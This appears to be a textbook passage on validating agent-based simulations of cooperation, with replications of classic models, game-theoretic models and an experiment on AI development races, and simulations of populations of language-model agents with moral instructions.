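Most of the models so far were simple enough to solve with a formula. A population that combines savers, coalitions and networks needs a simulation, and an incorrect program still produces numbers. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) argue in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* that mathematics is crucial for validating such simulations. It is therefore safest to start by simulating a model whose answers are already known, so that the program's output can be checked against them.

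### A model with 100 agents

The program below simulates the one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Every agent plays every other agent, and agents copy one another by the Fermi rule with selection strength β. The mutation rate is u.

```
create 100 agents: 1 cooperator and 99 defectors
repeat
    for each agent i                              (matching)
        payoff[i] = 0
        for each other agent j                    (payoffs)
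            if j cooperates, add 3/99 to payoff[i]
            if i cooperates, subtract 1/99 from payoff[i]
    pick agent A at random, then a different agent B
    with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × (payoff[B] − payoff[A])))
        A takes B's type                          (copying)
    with probability u
        A takes one of the two types at random    (mutation)
until all agents have the same type               (stopping rule)
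record the winning type and the number of updates
```

This stopping rule works only when u = 0, because otherwise a type that has died out can return. If u is above zero, the program should instead run for a fixed number of updates and record the average share of cooperators. The choice of u also affects how much the starting population matters. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, the starting population can influence the outcome however long the model runs.

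Payoffs here depend only on the number of cooperators, k, so a faster program can skip the individual decisions and give each cooperator 3(k − 1)/99 − 1 and each defector 3k/99. Ten thousand runs with selection switched off take about 10 million updates, which would require about 100 billion separate decisions to help or not if each were simulated. The shortcut stops working once agents have memories or positions.

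### Describing the model

Another researcher should be able to rebuild a model from its written description. The ODD protocol (the letters stand for Overview, Design concepts and Details) is a standard format for such descriptions. The current version, which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) published in *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models*, has seven elements:

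| ODD element | Entry for the 100-agent model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To find how often a lone cooperator takes over; the model must give 1% when selection is off |
| Entities, state variables and scales | 100 agents, each with a type and a payoff; no positions; time counted in updates |
| Process overview and scheduling | Everyone plays, then one agent may copy, then the same agent may mutate |
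| Design concepts | Agents imitate success but do not plan; chance enters through the choice of A and B, copying and mutation |
| Initialization | 1 cooperator and 99 defectors |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | The payoff calculation and the Fermi rule, including what happens when payoffs are equal |

An author has to state in the third row whether agents change one at a time or all together, and should state in the last row how the program handles ties. Journal articles often omit both. Grimm and colleagues also recommend pointing readers to the relevant parts of the code and describing the simulation experiments in a standard way. But a complete description doesn't show which entries the result depends on.

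### Checks with known answers

With β = 0 and u = 0, a lone cooperator should take over in 1% of runs, the neutral benchmark for 100 agents. The expected count in 10,000 runs is therefore about 100 takeovers, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A correct program will give between 80 and 120 takeovers about 95% of the time.

This check can catch mistakes that look harmless. Suppose the program goes through the agents in list order instead of picking A at random, and the lone cooperator is first on the list. It may be overwritten before any other agent can copy it, and it takes over in only 0.67% of runs. If it is last on the list, it takes over in 1.33%. Ten thousand runs would give about 67 or 133 takeovers, both too far from the expected 100 to be explained by chance.

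A time limit can cause larger errors. Most runs end quickly, since half the time the first change removes the lone cooperator, but a successful takeover takes about 19,600 updates on average. A program that stops each run after 10,000 updates will record about 14 takeovers instead of 100. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, criticise a similar problem in an earlier survey of games on grids, where many runs were less than a tenth of the length needed for the population to settle.

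The neutral check can't detect an error in the payoffs, because they have no effect at β = 0. At β = 0.01, the fixation formula gives 0.57% for a lone cooperator among defectors and 1.59% for a lone defector among cooperators, so 10,000 runs of each should produce about 57 and 159 takeovers. Comparing these counts still misses small errors. If agents accidentally play against themselves as well, the cooperator's figure becomes 0.58%, and it would take nearly ten million runs to detect the difference reliably. Printing the payoff of a lone cooperator among defectors reveals this error immediately, because it should be exactly −1 but is about −0.98 with self-play.

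Running the program with a larger population allows a comparison with the replicator equation. With 10,000 agents, β = 0.1 and no mutation, cooperators should fall from 99% to 1% in about 184 updates per agent. A separate run with selection off and mutation on checks the mutation step. Cooperators should then average 50% in the long run, whatever their starting share. Language models used as players need separate audits, since no formula gives the right answer for them.

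### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of both types and cooperators win 60 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for their true chance of winning is roughly 50% to 69%, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even chance. If they win 600 of 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 57% to 63%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

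Rare outcomes need more runs. If a lone cooperator takes over in 1% of runs, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no takeover, and a modeller could wrongly conclude that it never happens. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 0.57% above from the neutral 1%, a modeller needs about 3,700 runs. Counting the agents or generations inside a run as separate observations doesn't help, because the same chance events affect them all.

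More runs make an estimate more precise only for the exact settings in the program. Different settings require a sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes the assumptions and sees whether the conclusion survives. The fixation formula gives the cooperators' chance of taking over the 100-agent model from three starting points:

| β | From 1 cooperator | From 50 | From 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
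| 0 | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 37% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 0.003% |

Someone who ran only the case with β = 0.01 and 90 initial cooperators would see cooperators win 85% of the time, even though selection works against them at every step. The right baseline is the 90% they would win by chance, not 50%. The table also shows why varying β from a single starting share isn't enough.

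Trying every combination of settings quickly requires a large number of runs. In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia combined five networks, ten degrees of synchrony, eleven payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and eight levels of noise in imitation. At 30 runs per combination, the total is 132,000. When a full grid is too large, the modeller can draw combinations at random and concentrate later runs near the settings where the winner changes.

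Sensitivity analysis covers only the alternatives that the modeller thinks of. Independent reimplementation, in which someone else writes a new program from the published description, can uncover choices that the author never noticed making. Wilensky and Rand (2007) found in *Making Models Match* that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models had never been replicated by anyone but their original developers. Three of those classics show what reimplementation can reveal.

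### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Each agent played its eight neighbours and itself, earning 1 when both cooperated, a temptation payoff T when it defected against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Then every agent simultaneously adopted the type of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. At T = 1.85, cooperators made up about 32% of the population from most starting points.

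Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that nature has no global clock to make everyone change at once. They reran the model with agents updating their strategies one at a time, starting from a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. Within about a hundred generations, everyone defected. Cooperation partly recovered when agents responded to out-of-date scores, and recovered more as the delay grew.

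The scores along a straight border between the two types explain much of the difference. At T = 1.85, a cooperator on the border earns 6, from five cooperating neighbours and itself. The defectors facing it exploit three cooperators each and earn 5.55. If all of these defectors revise at once, they all become cooperators and the border advances by a row. If only one revises, the defectors on either side of it then exploit four cooperators each and earn 7.4. The best-scoring cooperator next to the convert earns 7, so the convert goes back to defecting at its next turn. A defector at the corner of a block exploits five cooperators and earns 9.25. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so defection keeps spreading from the corners whether agents revise together or one at a time.

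Nowak and May replied with Sebastian Bonhoeffer in 1994 that their essential results hold in continuous time, with irregular arrangements of agents, and with some randomness in who wins a site. Both sides were right about different settings. In *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) rebuild the model for a textbook and make four small changes to the T = 1.85 case. Cooperation can't be sustained if agents revise their strategies one at a time. It also fails to emerge if agents stop playing against themselves, or if two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of nothing. If agents choose at random 5% of the time, cooperators fall to about 3%, and nearly all of those come from the random choices. Yet at T = 1.3, with all four changes made together, more than half the population cooperates in the long run.

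Timing also matters less under other copying rules. Grilo and Correia (2011), in *Effects of asynchronism on evolutionary games*, find that updating one agent at a time harms cooperation only when agents are very likely to imitate their most successful neighbours, as Nowak and May's always do. Otherwise, it generally helps cooperators if it has any effect. Huberman and Glance's objection therefore applies to the original model but not in general.

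Without self-play, ties make the long-run level of cooperation in this grid at T = 1.4 differ sharply from the levels at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At exactly 1.4, a defector exploiting five cooperators earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours, so the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. Rounding errors can also break this tie, because in standard computer arithmetic adding 1.4 five times doesn't give exactly 7, although multiplying 1.4 by five does.

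### Cooperation between agents with similar tags

Ties mattered again in a 2001 model by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod. Each of 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation, it meets a few others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent is then compared with another chosen at random, and the higher scorer leaves a copy. With three meetings per generation, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. Riolo and colleagues concluded that helping those with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

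Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, wrote two independent programs from the description. The two agreed closely with each other but not always with the original, which led them to try several variants:

| Version | Helping with 2 meetings | Helping with 3 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Rebuilt, ties settled at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
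| Rebuilt, current agent survives ties | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Agents help only if the difference in tags is strictly less than tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties settled at random | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| Slight errors in copying tags, ties settled at random | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The tenfold gap at two meetings arose because the original article didn't specify which agent reproduces when two scores are equal. When the current agent survived ties, the simulation matched the published figures almost exactly.

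The change in the fourth row is more damaging. In the original, an agent with zero tolerance still has to help anyone with an identical tag, because a difference of zero is "no more than" zero, so no agent could refuse to help its own clones. Replacing "no more than" with "less than" lets agents refuse, and helping disappears completely. Earlier, tag-based cooperation failed once impostors displayed the cooperators' signal without helping. The original comparison rule had unintentionally excluded such impostors.

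Cooperation also did not need tolerance, its supposed mechanism, when ties were broken at random. With three meetings, cooperation was slightly higher without tolerance. But under the tie rule that matched the original, fixing tolerance at zero eliminated helping. This is probably because no two agents start with the same tag, so nobody helps and everyone scores zero. If current agents survive every tie, clones never become common enough to help one another, whereas random tie-breaking produces them by chance.

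Edmonds and Hales therefore claim only that making agents help others with identical tags can establish cooperation, provided that groups of clones can copy themselves exactly. The last row of the table shows why they add this condition.

### Axelrod's norms over a million generations

Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Bolder agents defect more readily, and each defection gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. More vengeful agents are more likely to punish defections they see, and each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector. Because punishers lose points, the norm against defection tends to collapse. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and let it pass. The norm became established in all five runs of 100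 generations, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran their rebuilt version of Axelrod's model 1,000 times for a million generations each, two million times as many generations in total as he had run. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but by the end it had usually collapsed, which more runs of the original length would not have shown.

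Once hardly anyone defects, the norm becomes vulnerable, because the few remaining defections are ones that others are unlikely to see, and an agent who fails to punish them is rarely caught. Vengefulness can then drift down without affecting anyone's score. If a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is low, it defects with little risk of punishment and its type spreads. This also explains why the same study found, surprisingly, that raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 makes the norm last in almost all runs. Agents then defect slightly more often, which gives the others enough occasions to punish those who don't punish.

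The norm also collapsed sooner when Galan and Izquierdo reduced the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%, and when they cut the points that both punisher and punished lose in a metanorm punishment to a tenth, which they consider more realistic. In the original model, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. They also tried three other selection rules that, like Axelrod's, favour successful agents. Under one of these, in which the higher scorer of two random agents reproduced, collapse was nearly certain in the long run. They stress that they are not criticising Axelrod, who didn't have the computing power for such tests in 1986.

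Their result depended on how they handled ties. When nobody defects, all 20 agents score the same, and Axelrod's rule, read literally, gives each of them two offspring. He didn't say how to bring the population back to 20. Galan and Izquierdo removed half the offspring at random, which makes vengefulness fluctuate widely from one generation to the next. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (2010), Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues instead gave each agent one offspring whenever all scores were equal. The norm then collapsed in 12.8% of 1,000 runs, compared with nearly 70% in the earlier study. They argue that duplicating everyone defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to reward agents who do better than the rest.

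Mahmoud and colleagues also tested more mutation rates and found that lower ones don't always hasten collapse. The norm collapsed most often at a rate of about 0.5%, in 80% of runs, and never at 0.01%. But they ran each setting only ten times. Eight collapses out of ten are compatible with a true collapse rate from 49% to 94%, so the mutation rate at which the norm is most fragile remains uncertain.

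## A worked case: races to develop AI

A race to develop AI is a winner-take-all competition in which taking care slows a team down. Researchers have studied such races with a short algebraic model, then with models of populations and networks, and then in an experiment with people, so the case shows what happens to a model's conclusions as researchers extend and test it.

The starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is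 the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × safety more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

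safety = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether, while better information increases it. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows.

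So far, all the teams have had the same preferences. Suppose instead that one of the two teams is prosocial. It has no enmity, so it wants a working AI but doesn't mind which team builds it. It chooses full safety. Its rival, still with an enmity of 1, responds with a safety of 0.82 and wins two thirds of the races. Both teams are much safer than if both were selfish, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

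### A population of racing teams

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team works out its best choice once. Han, Pereira and colleagues instead simulate a population of 100 teams in *To regulate or not* (2019). The teams race in pairs and copy one another by the Fermi rule. A safe team needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe team is faster by a factor s and needs W/s. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p_r, the disaster risk, of losing everything it has earned.

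In each round, teams also divide a small market income of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and a safe team pays 1 for its precautions. Two safe teams therefore earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When a safe team races an unsafe one at s = 1.5, the safe team earns 0.6 per round and the unsafe team earns 2.4.

The prize is far larger. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, two safe teams each win half the prize in 100 rounds, or 50 per round. An unsafe team that races a safe one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, or 150 per round, and two unsafe teams win 75 each. Adding the market income, and multiplying an unsafe team's total by 1 − p_r, gives these average payoffs per round at a disaster risk of 50%:

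| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team earns | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Safe teams behave prosocially, since any team earns more against a safe rival than against an unsafe one.

### The zone in which safety is better but loses

In a short race, the market income is small enough to ignore. Two safe teams then earn B/2W each, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Mutual safety pays better if 1 is greater than (1 − p_r)s, which means

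p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find which type is more common in the long run, Han and colleagues use risk dominance, which compares the types as if safe and unsafe rivals were equally likely. A safe team wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and the unsafe team wins it s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety therefore has the advantage if 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p_r), or

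p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two values, safety is better for the teams, but unsafe play spreads. At s = 1.5, this dilemma zone runs from 33% to 78%. Below it, unsafe play spreads and is also better for the teams, so Han and colleagues warn that enforcing safety there would do harm. Above it, safe play prevails without enforcement. With five teams in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

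Unsafe teams earn more than safe ones, whatever their share of the population, until the risk of disaster reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Between 67% and 78%, either type earns more once it is common enough, but unsafe teams take over from a wider range of starting shares. Even at a risk of 90%, safe teams must make up about 17% of the population before they earn more, so an industry that starts out unsafe could stay that way for a long time.

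These boundaries depend on counting payoffs per round, which makes a quickly won prize worth more than the same prize won slowly. If teams compare their total winnings instead, the boundaries no longer depend on the speed advantage s. Mutual safety is then better at any disaster risk above zero, but unsafe play still spreads at risks up to 67%. Counting per round suits firms that enter a new race as soon as they finish one, but it is hard to justify for a race that happens only once.

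Retaliation barely helps in a short race. Han and colleagues include a conditional team that plays tit-for-tat, so it acts safely in the first round. The unsafe rival gains its lead in that round and keeps it, so retaliation lowers the rival's payoff only from 76.2 to 76.0.

Inspections are almost as weak, because an unsafe team that is caught loses only that round's market income. Even if inspectors always caught unsafe teams, the upper boundary would fall by less than two percentage points. If a caught team also forfeited the prize, a 56% chance of being caught during the race would be enough to give safety the advantage when the disaster risk is 50%.

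In a race of a million rounds, market income matters far more than the prize. Without inspections, teams are better off all playing safe only if the disaster risk is above 50%, but conditional teams have the advantage over unsafe ones from 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between these values. This conclusion depends on a questionable entry in their payoff table. A conditional team that meets an unsafe rival plays unsafe after the first round, yet the table gives it no disaster risk. If it had the same risk as its rival, conditional teams would gain the advantage only above 50%, and there would be no reason to encourage risk-taking.

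### Teams with many rivals

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models teams that race and copy only their neighbours on a network. Each team is either always safe or always unsafe. On a square lattice, where every team has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as in a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks of 1,000 teams, where the average is also about four neighbours but a few hubs have many more, unsafe play is much rarer in short races. This reduction is clearest towards the top of the dilemma zone and disappears near the bottom. It is larger on networks where a team's rivals also tend to race one another.

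Hubs matter because Cimpeanu and colleagues add up each team's payoffs over all its races. At a disaster risk of 50%, a hub with 40 neighbours usually earns far more in total than a neighbour with four races, whatever the hub's type, so its neighbours copy it. As they do, an unsafe hub's payoff per race falls from 76.2 to 38.5, while a safe hub's rises towards 51. A safe hub among its imitators therefore earns 2,040 in total and an unsafe one 1,540, and when two such hubs compare payoffs, the unsafe one is likely to switch. Copying has created assortment, so the contest between hubs depends on which type does better against itself. This process can't start on a lattice, because no team there can earn more by entering more races.

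The result disappears if teams compare average payoffs. The safe hub then has a payoff of 51, and an unsafe neighbour that races only safe teams has 76.2, so the hub copies the neighbour. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, scale-free networks behaved almost like lattices. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku had already found in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) that the advantage of these networks for cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma shrank to nothing as they moved gradually from summed to averaged payoffs.

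*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) demonstrates another drawback of summing payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff can change the outcome on an uneven network, because a hub collects the extra amount once for each neighbour. Averaging avoids this problem. Summing is reasonable if firms imitate whoever is richest, and averaging is reasonable if they look at the return on each project or if every additional market is costly to enter. Cimpeanu and colleagues' advice that more diverse networks reduce the need for regulation therefore holds only if firms imitate those with the highest total payoffs.

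They also tried making some teams permanently safe, starting with those that had the most neighbours. In long races, one such team at the largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 teams safe, even when unsafe play would have given them higher payoffs. But the permanently safe teams never copy anyone, however badly they do. Like Hintze and Adami's mimics, they need a sponsor to keep them going regardless of their payoff.

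### An experiment with 340 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of the race. Of the 471 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 completed it. Each participant represented a company and raced one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players also earned the same market incomes as above, between 0.6 and 2.4 per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player in front then won 100 points, worth £2, or each won 50 if they were level.

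Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Playing Unsafe did not end the race sooner, so the relevant comparison is of total payoffs rather than payoffs per round. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk) each. Always choosing Safe was therefore better for both players only if the maximum risk was above 13%. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

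Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round onwards participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected choices to reflect people's attitudes to risk. They measured these attitudes by asking participants to pick one of six gambles, but the gamble people picked did not predict how they raced.

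The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results didn't match their original model and a revised model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant if every participant counts as an independent observation, but not in regressions that allow for the dependence between paired players and control for nationality and other factors. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the 10% group played months later. The eight-point gap is therefore weak evidence that people respond to risk.

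### Rivals' moves and race position

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. The estimated strength of this effect depends on the analysis. The regression the researchers planned in advance allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. Its coefficient for the rival's move is less than half as large as in the comparable later regression (0.28 against 0.64) and narrowly misses significance. The researchers paired players at random, so most of the similarity within a pair probably still comes from the players' influence on each other, but the data don't establish how much one move affects the next.

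The evidence for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign, so players further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers overall, but this is expected because Unsafe moves are faster.

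People who began with an Unsafe move had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe later, but this effect is also not statistically significant once the regression includes the rival's moves and the race position. Together, these factors predict little, as the regressions reach at most 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent.

Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and as associations, not causes. They also acknowledge that every group faced the same competition. Without participants who raced alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show that competition made people act less safely.

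### The model fitted afterwards

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

The copier that starts with Unsafe shows why unconditional safety fails. Against an always-safe rival, it plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on, so it finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it has only a 10% chance of a setback, and its expected score is 99 points, compared with 59 for each of two always-safe players.

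With strong selection, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is always-unsafe. At 60% it is the copier that starts with Unsafe, and at 90% it is the copier that starts with Safe. The copier that starts with Safe succeeds partly because it loses to always-unsafe rivals. It stays half a step behind such a rival throughout, and because only winners can suffer a setback, it keeps about 17 points from the market. An always-unsafe player in its place would expect 7. Much of the model's safety at high risk therefore depends on the rule that exempts losers from setbacks.

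Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse*, their paper, gives the strong-selection predictions as percentages. The last column below follows from symmetry. Without selection, the four strategies are equally common on average, and each has a counterpart that makes the opposite moves, so half of all moves are Unsafe at every level of risk.

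| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Model with strong selection (β = 2) | Model without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% | 50% |

The strong-selection version misses by 35 to 54 percentage points, while a model in which payoffs have no effect misses by 6 to 14. Unsurprisingly, then, Fernández Domingos and Han found that very weak selection (β = 0.01) fit best when they fixed the mutation rate at 5%. At that value, an agent copies someone who earned 10 points more with a probability of only 52.5%. Small biases can add up over many rounds of copying, so the fitted model can still tilt towards Unsafe play when the risk is low. But much of its improvement over the strong-selection version comes from weakening the incentives the model was supposed to explain.

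The fit is also an easy test, because the researchers adjusted the model to three numbers they had already seen, two of them almost identical. The model correctly predicted more Unsafe play in the 10% group, which counts in its favour, but the differences between the groups make this success hard to interpret. A harder test would be to fit β to two of the groups and predict the third, or to predict what people do when the prize changes.

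The model also describes a different process from the experiment. Its percentages are long-run averages for a population in which agents keep copying one another, whereas each participant played one short race and saw only one rival's results. None of the four strategies takes race position into account, so the model can't explain the effect in the study's title. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the two copying strategies as rough stand-ins for players who respond to being behind. The model shows that a mixture of simple strategies can produce roughly the observed amount of Unsafe play, although many other mixtures could do the same.

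### What the race models leave out

When Han and colleagues call an outcome better for all, they mean better for the teams. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders h times what the team itself loses. In a short race, mutual safety is then better for everyone, outsiders included, if

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With s = 1.5 and h = 9, the lower boundary falls from 33% to 3.3%. The upper boundary stays at 78%, because outsiders' losses don't affect which teams other teams copy. The dilemma zone then covers most of the range, including nearly all the cases where Han and colleagues warn against enforcing safety.

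They consider disasters that also hit the safe rival, and report that this makes little difference in short races. But the rival can lose only what it has earned from the race, and a safe team that is losing to an unsafe one earns just 0.6 per round. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also counts only losses to the players, models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe hits every player equally, and argues that raising the risk still doesn't stop the race.

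The evolutionary versions also assume that another race always follows. Teams learn which behaviour works by watching many others succeed or fail, and disasters only reduce the average payoff. If the first winner gains lasting control, or the first disaster is bad enough, there may be no later race in which to apply what was learned. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits that case better because its teams reason in advance about a single race.

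Finally, the model's rules don't change during a race. Han and colleagues note that discovering unsafe work could lengthen a race and that people's trust in AI could also affect how long it takes, but their model includes neither effect. Han adds that the data needed to estimate the disaster risk and the gain from cutting corners usually don't exist early in a technology's development, so governments are likely to act only once a race is under way.

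A safety rule introduced late in a race can make cutting corners more profitable. Suppose that in the 100-round race, with a disaster risk of 50%, a regulator makes everyone work safely from round 50 onwards. An unsafe team has by then completed 75 of its 100 steps and a safe rival 50, so the unsafe team still wins, in round 75. It has cut corners in only two thirds of its rounds, which lowers its disaster risk from 50% to 33% and raises its expected prize per round from 75 to 89. Teams that expect such a rule have more reason to cut corners before it takes effect, unless the rule also removes the lead they gained by doing so.

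Han describes later models in which teams can make safety agreements before the race and face penalties only if they break them. In the models, these agreements lead to good outcomes without penalising risk-taking where it is worthwhile.

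## Populations of language models and evolving programs

In the race models, each team follows one of a few fixed rules, such as always playing Safe, so the modeller knows in advance what each type will do. A language model agent follows a prompt, such as an instruction to maximise its own points, and the modeller has to observe how it behaves. Such an agent can handle situations that nobody programmed, like negotiating a contract or judging a stranger's motives. But "selfish" and "cooperative" then describe the agent's instructions, and the behaviour those instructions produce may change with the model or the wording.

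Language models don't reproduce, so a population of them evolves only if the researcher adds a rule for copying something. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society whose agents have children who inherit their parents' moral instructions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who copy the model and instruction of someone whose AI assistant earns more. Other researchers measure how each type of agent scores against every other type and put the scores into the replicator equation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for one model under three instructions, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does it for six models under the same instruction. The agents in *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) are short programs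 rather than language models, and they reproduce by overwriting one another, without an added copying rule.

| Study | Agents | Population | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5-mini with one of four moral instructions | 8 at the start | The instruction, by inheritance |
| Willis and colleagues | Programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini | 512 users | The choice of model and instruction, by the Fermi rule |
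| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Programs written by Kimi-K2 | Shares of a very large population | The instruction, by the replicator equation |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six language models | Shares of a very large population | The choice of model, by the replicator equation |
| Jha and colleagues | Machine code, random at first | 16,384 programs | The code, by overwriting |

### Selfish agents in a society of hunter-gatherers

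In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, agents gather plants, hunt, talk, share food, rob and fight. They die when their health runs out or they grow too old. Each run starts with two agents of each type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who care in return, kin-focused agents about their families and selfish agents about themselves. A type survives a run if at least one member is alive after 80 steps.

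| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals support this, since selfish agents survived 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents 12. If the instructions made no difference, each type would survive 8.5 runs on average, and a given type would survive four or fewer only about 3% of the time. The results for individual settings are much weaker evidence. In the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. When food was scarce or agents had less time to talk, selfish agents survived one run in four and kin-focused agents none.

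The result also depends on how the researchers define selfishness. Newborns start with so little health that they typically need food from a parent, but selfish agents never feed their children. This makes it harder for them to raise offspring, even if selfishness helps them against rivals. The kin-focused type is closer to the AI that Hendrycks fears, because it looks after its own and treats everyone else as a means. It survived most often in the baseline, partly by exploiting the universal agents' help.

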